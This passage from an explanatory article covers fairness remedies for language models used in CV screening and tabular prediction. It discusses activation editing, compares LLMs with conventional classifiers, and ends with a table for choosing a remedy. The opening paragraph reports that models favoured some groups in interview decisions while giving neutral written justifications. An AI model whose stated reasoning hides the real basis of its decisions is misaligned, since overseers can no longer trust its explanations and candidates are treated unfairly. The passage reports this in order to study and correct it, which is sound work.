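A model's decisions may be biased even when its written reasoning shows no sign of it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen CVs under instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. The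 models gave neutral justifications in their written reasoning.

Their remedy edits the model's activations while it runs. They find the direction $\mathbf{u}$ that separates, say, male from female examples, and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along it. Each activation $\mathbf{v}$ then moves to that midpoint:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

This kept the difference below 2.5 per cent in every test, with a loss on a general knowledge test that ranged from under 0.5 per cent for some models to 3.7 per cent for others. It requires access to the model's weights. Like criticism based on matched pairs, it addresses only the effect of the attribute itself, so the parity ratio might barely change.

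### Using a conventional classifier

For data that already sit in a table, the best remedy may be to stop using a language model. This table gives some of the results of Li and colleagues on Adult, with the gap between men's and women's selection rates in the last column:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifiers, no remedy | 0.849 | 0.181 |
| Conventional classifiers, average of eight remedies | 0.834 | 0.108 |
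| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.768 | 0.262 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight ways of choosing examples | 0.785 | 0.154 |
| Four stronger models, same eight ways | 0.766 | 0.210 |

The stronger models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They are no longer the best available, but the results do not suggest that greater general ability makes these predictions fairer. Even fine-tuning on all the training data, at about $8 and an hour per run, did not make a language model significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of 18 comparisons.

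Li and colleagues did not test an optimised fairness instruction. They also trained their conventional classifiers on 80 per cent of each dataset but included only 16 examples in the prompts. Conventional methods lose much of their advantage when labels are scarce. Cherepanova and colleagues trained CatBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, on 50 examples with a fairness constraint. Its parity ratio was 0.57 on Adult and between 0.75 and 0.85 on the other three datasets, so it never reached 0.9. These results and those of Xian and colleagues suggest that a conventional classifier becomes the better choice at around 1,000 labelled cases, though the number will vary with the data.

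### Which remedy to try first

A team can use remedies that depend on a person's group at prediction time only where the law allows group-specific rules. Where it doesn't, the team should treat the group as unknown.

| What the team has | Group known for each new case? | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| A table with about 1,000 or more true outcomes | Either | A conventional classifier with a fairness method |
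| Label probabilities, no true outcomes | Yes | A separate cut-off for each group, for demographic parity |
| Label probabilities and several hundred cases with known outcomes and groups | No | A correction fitted to the model's estimates of outcome and group |
| Answers only, few true outcomes | Yes | Few-shot examples with a different positive share for each group |
| Answers only, few true outcomes | No | A search for a fairness instruction |
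| Visible reasoning that relies on stereotypes | No | A fairness reward model |
| The model's weights, and matched pairs that get different answers | No | Editing the activations |
| The model's weights and thousands of labelled texts | No | A fairness penalty in training |

The search still requires the group membership of the people in its own data. A team can also combine remedies. Xian and colleagues suggest fitting their correction after a prompt-based method to reduce the remaining disparity.
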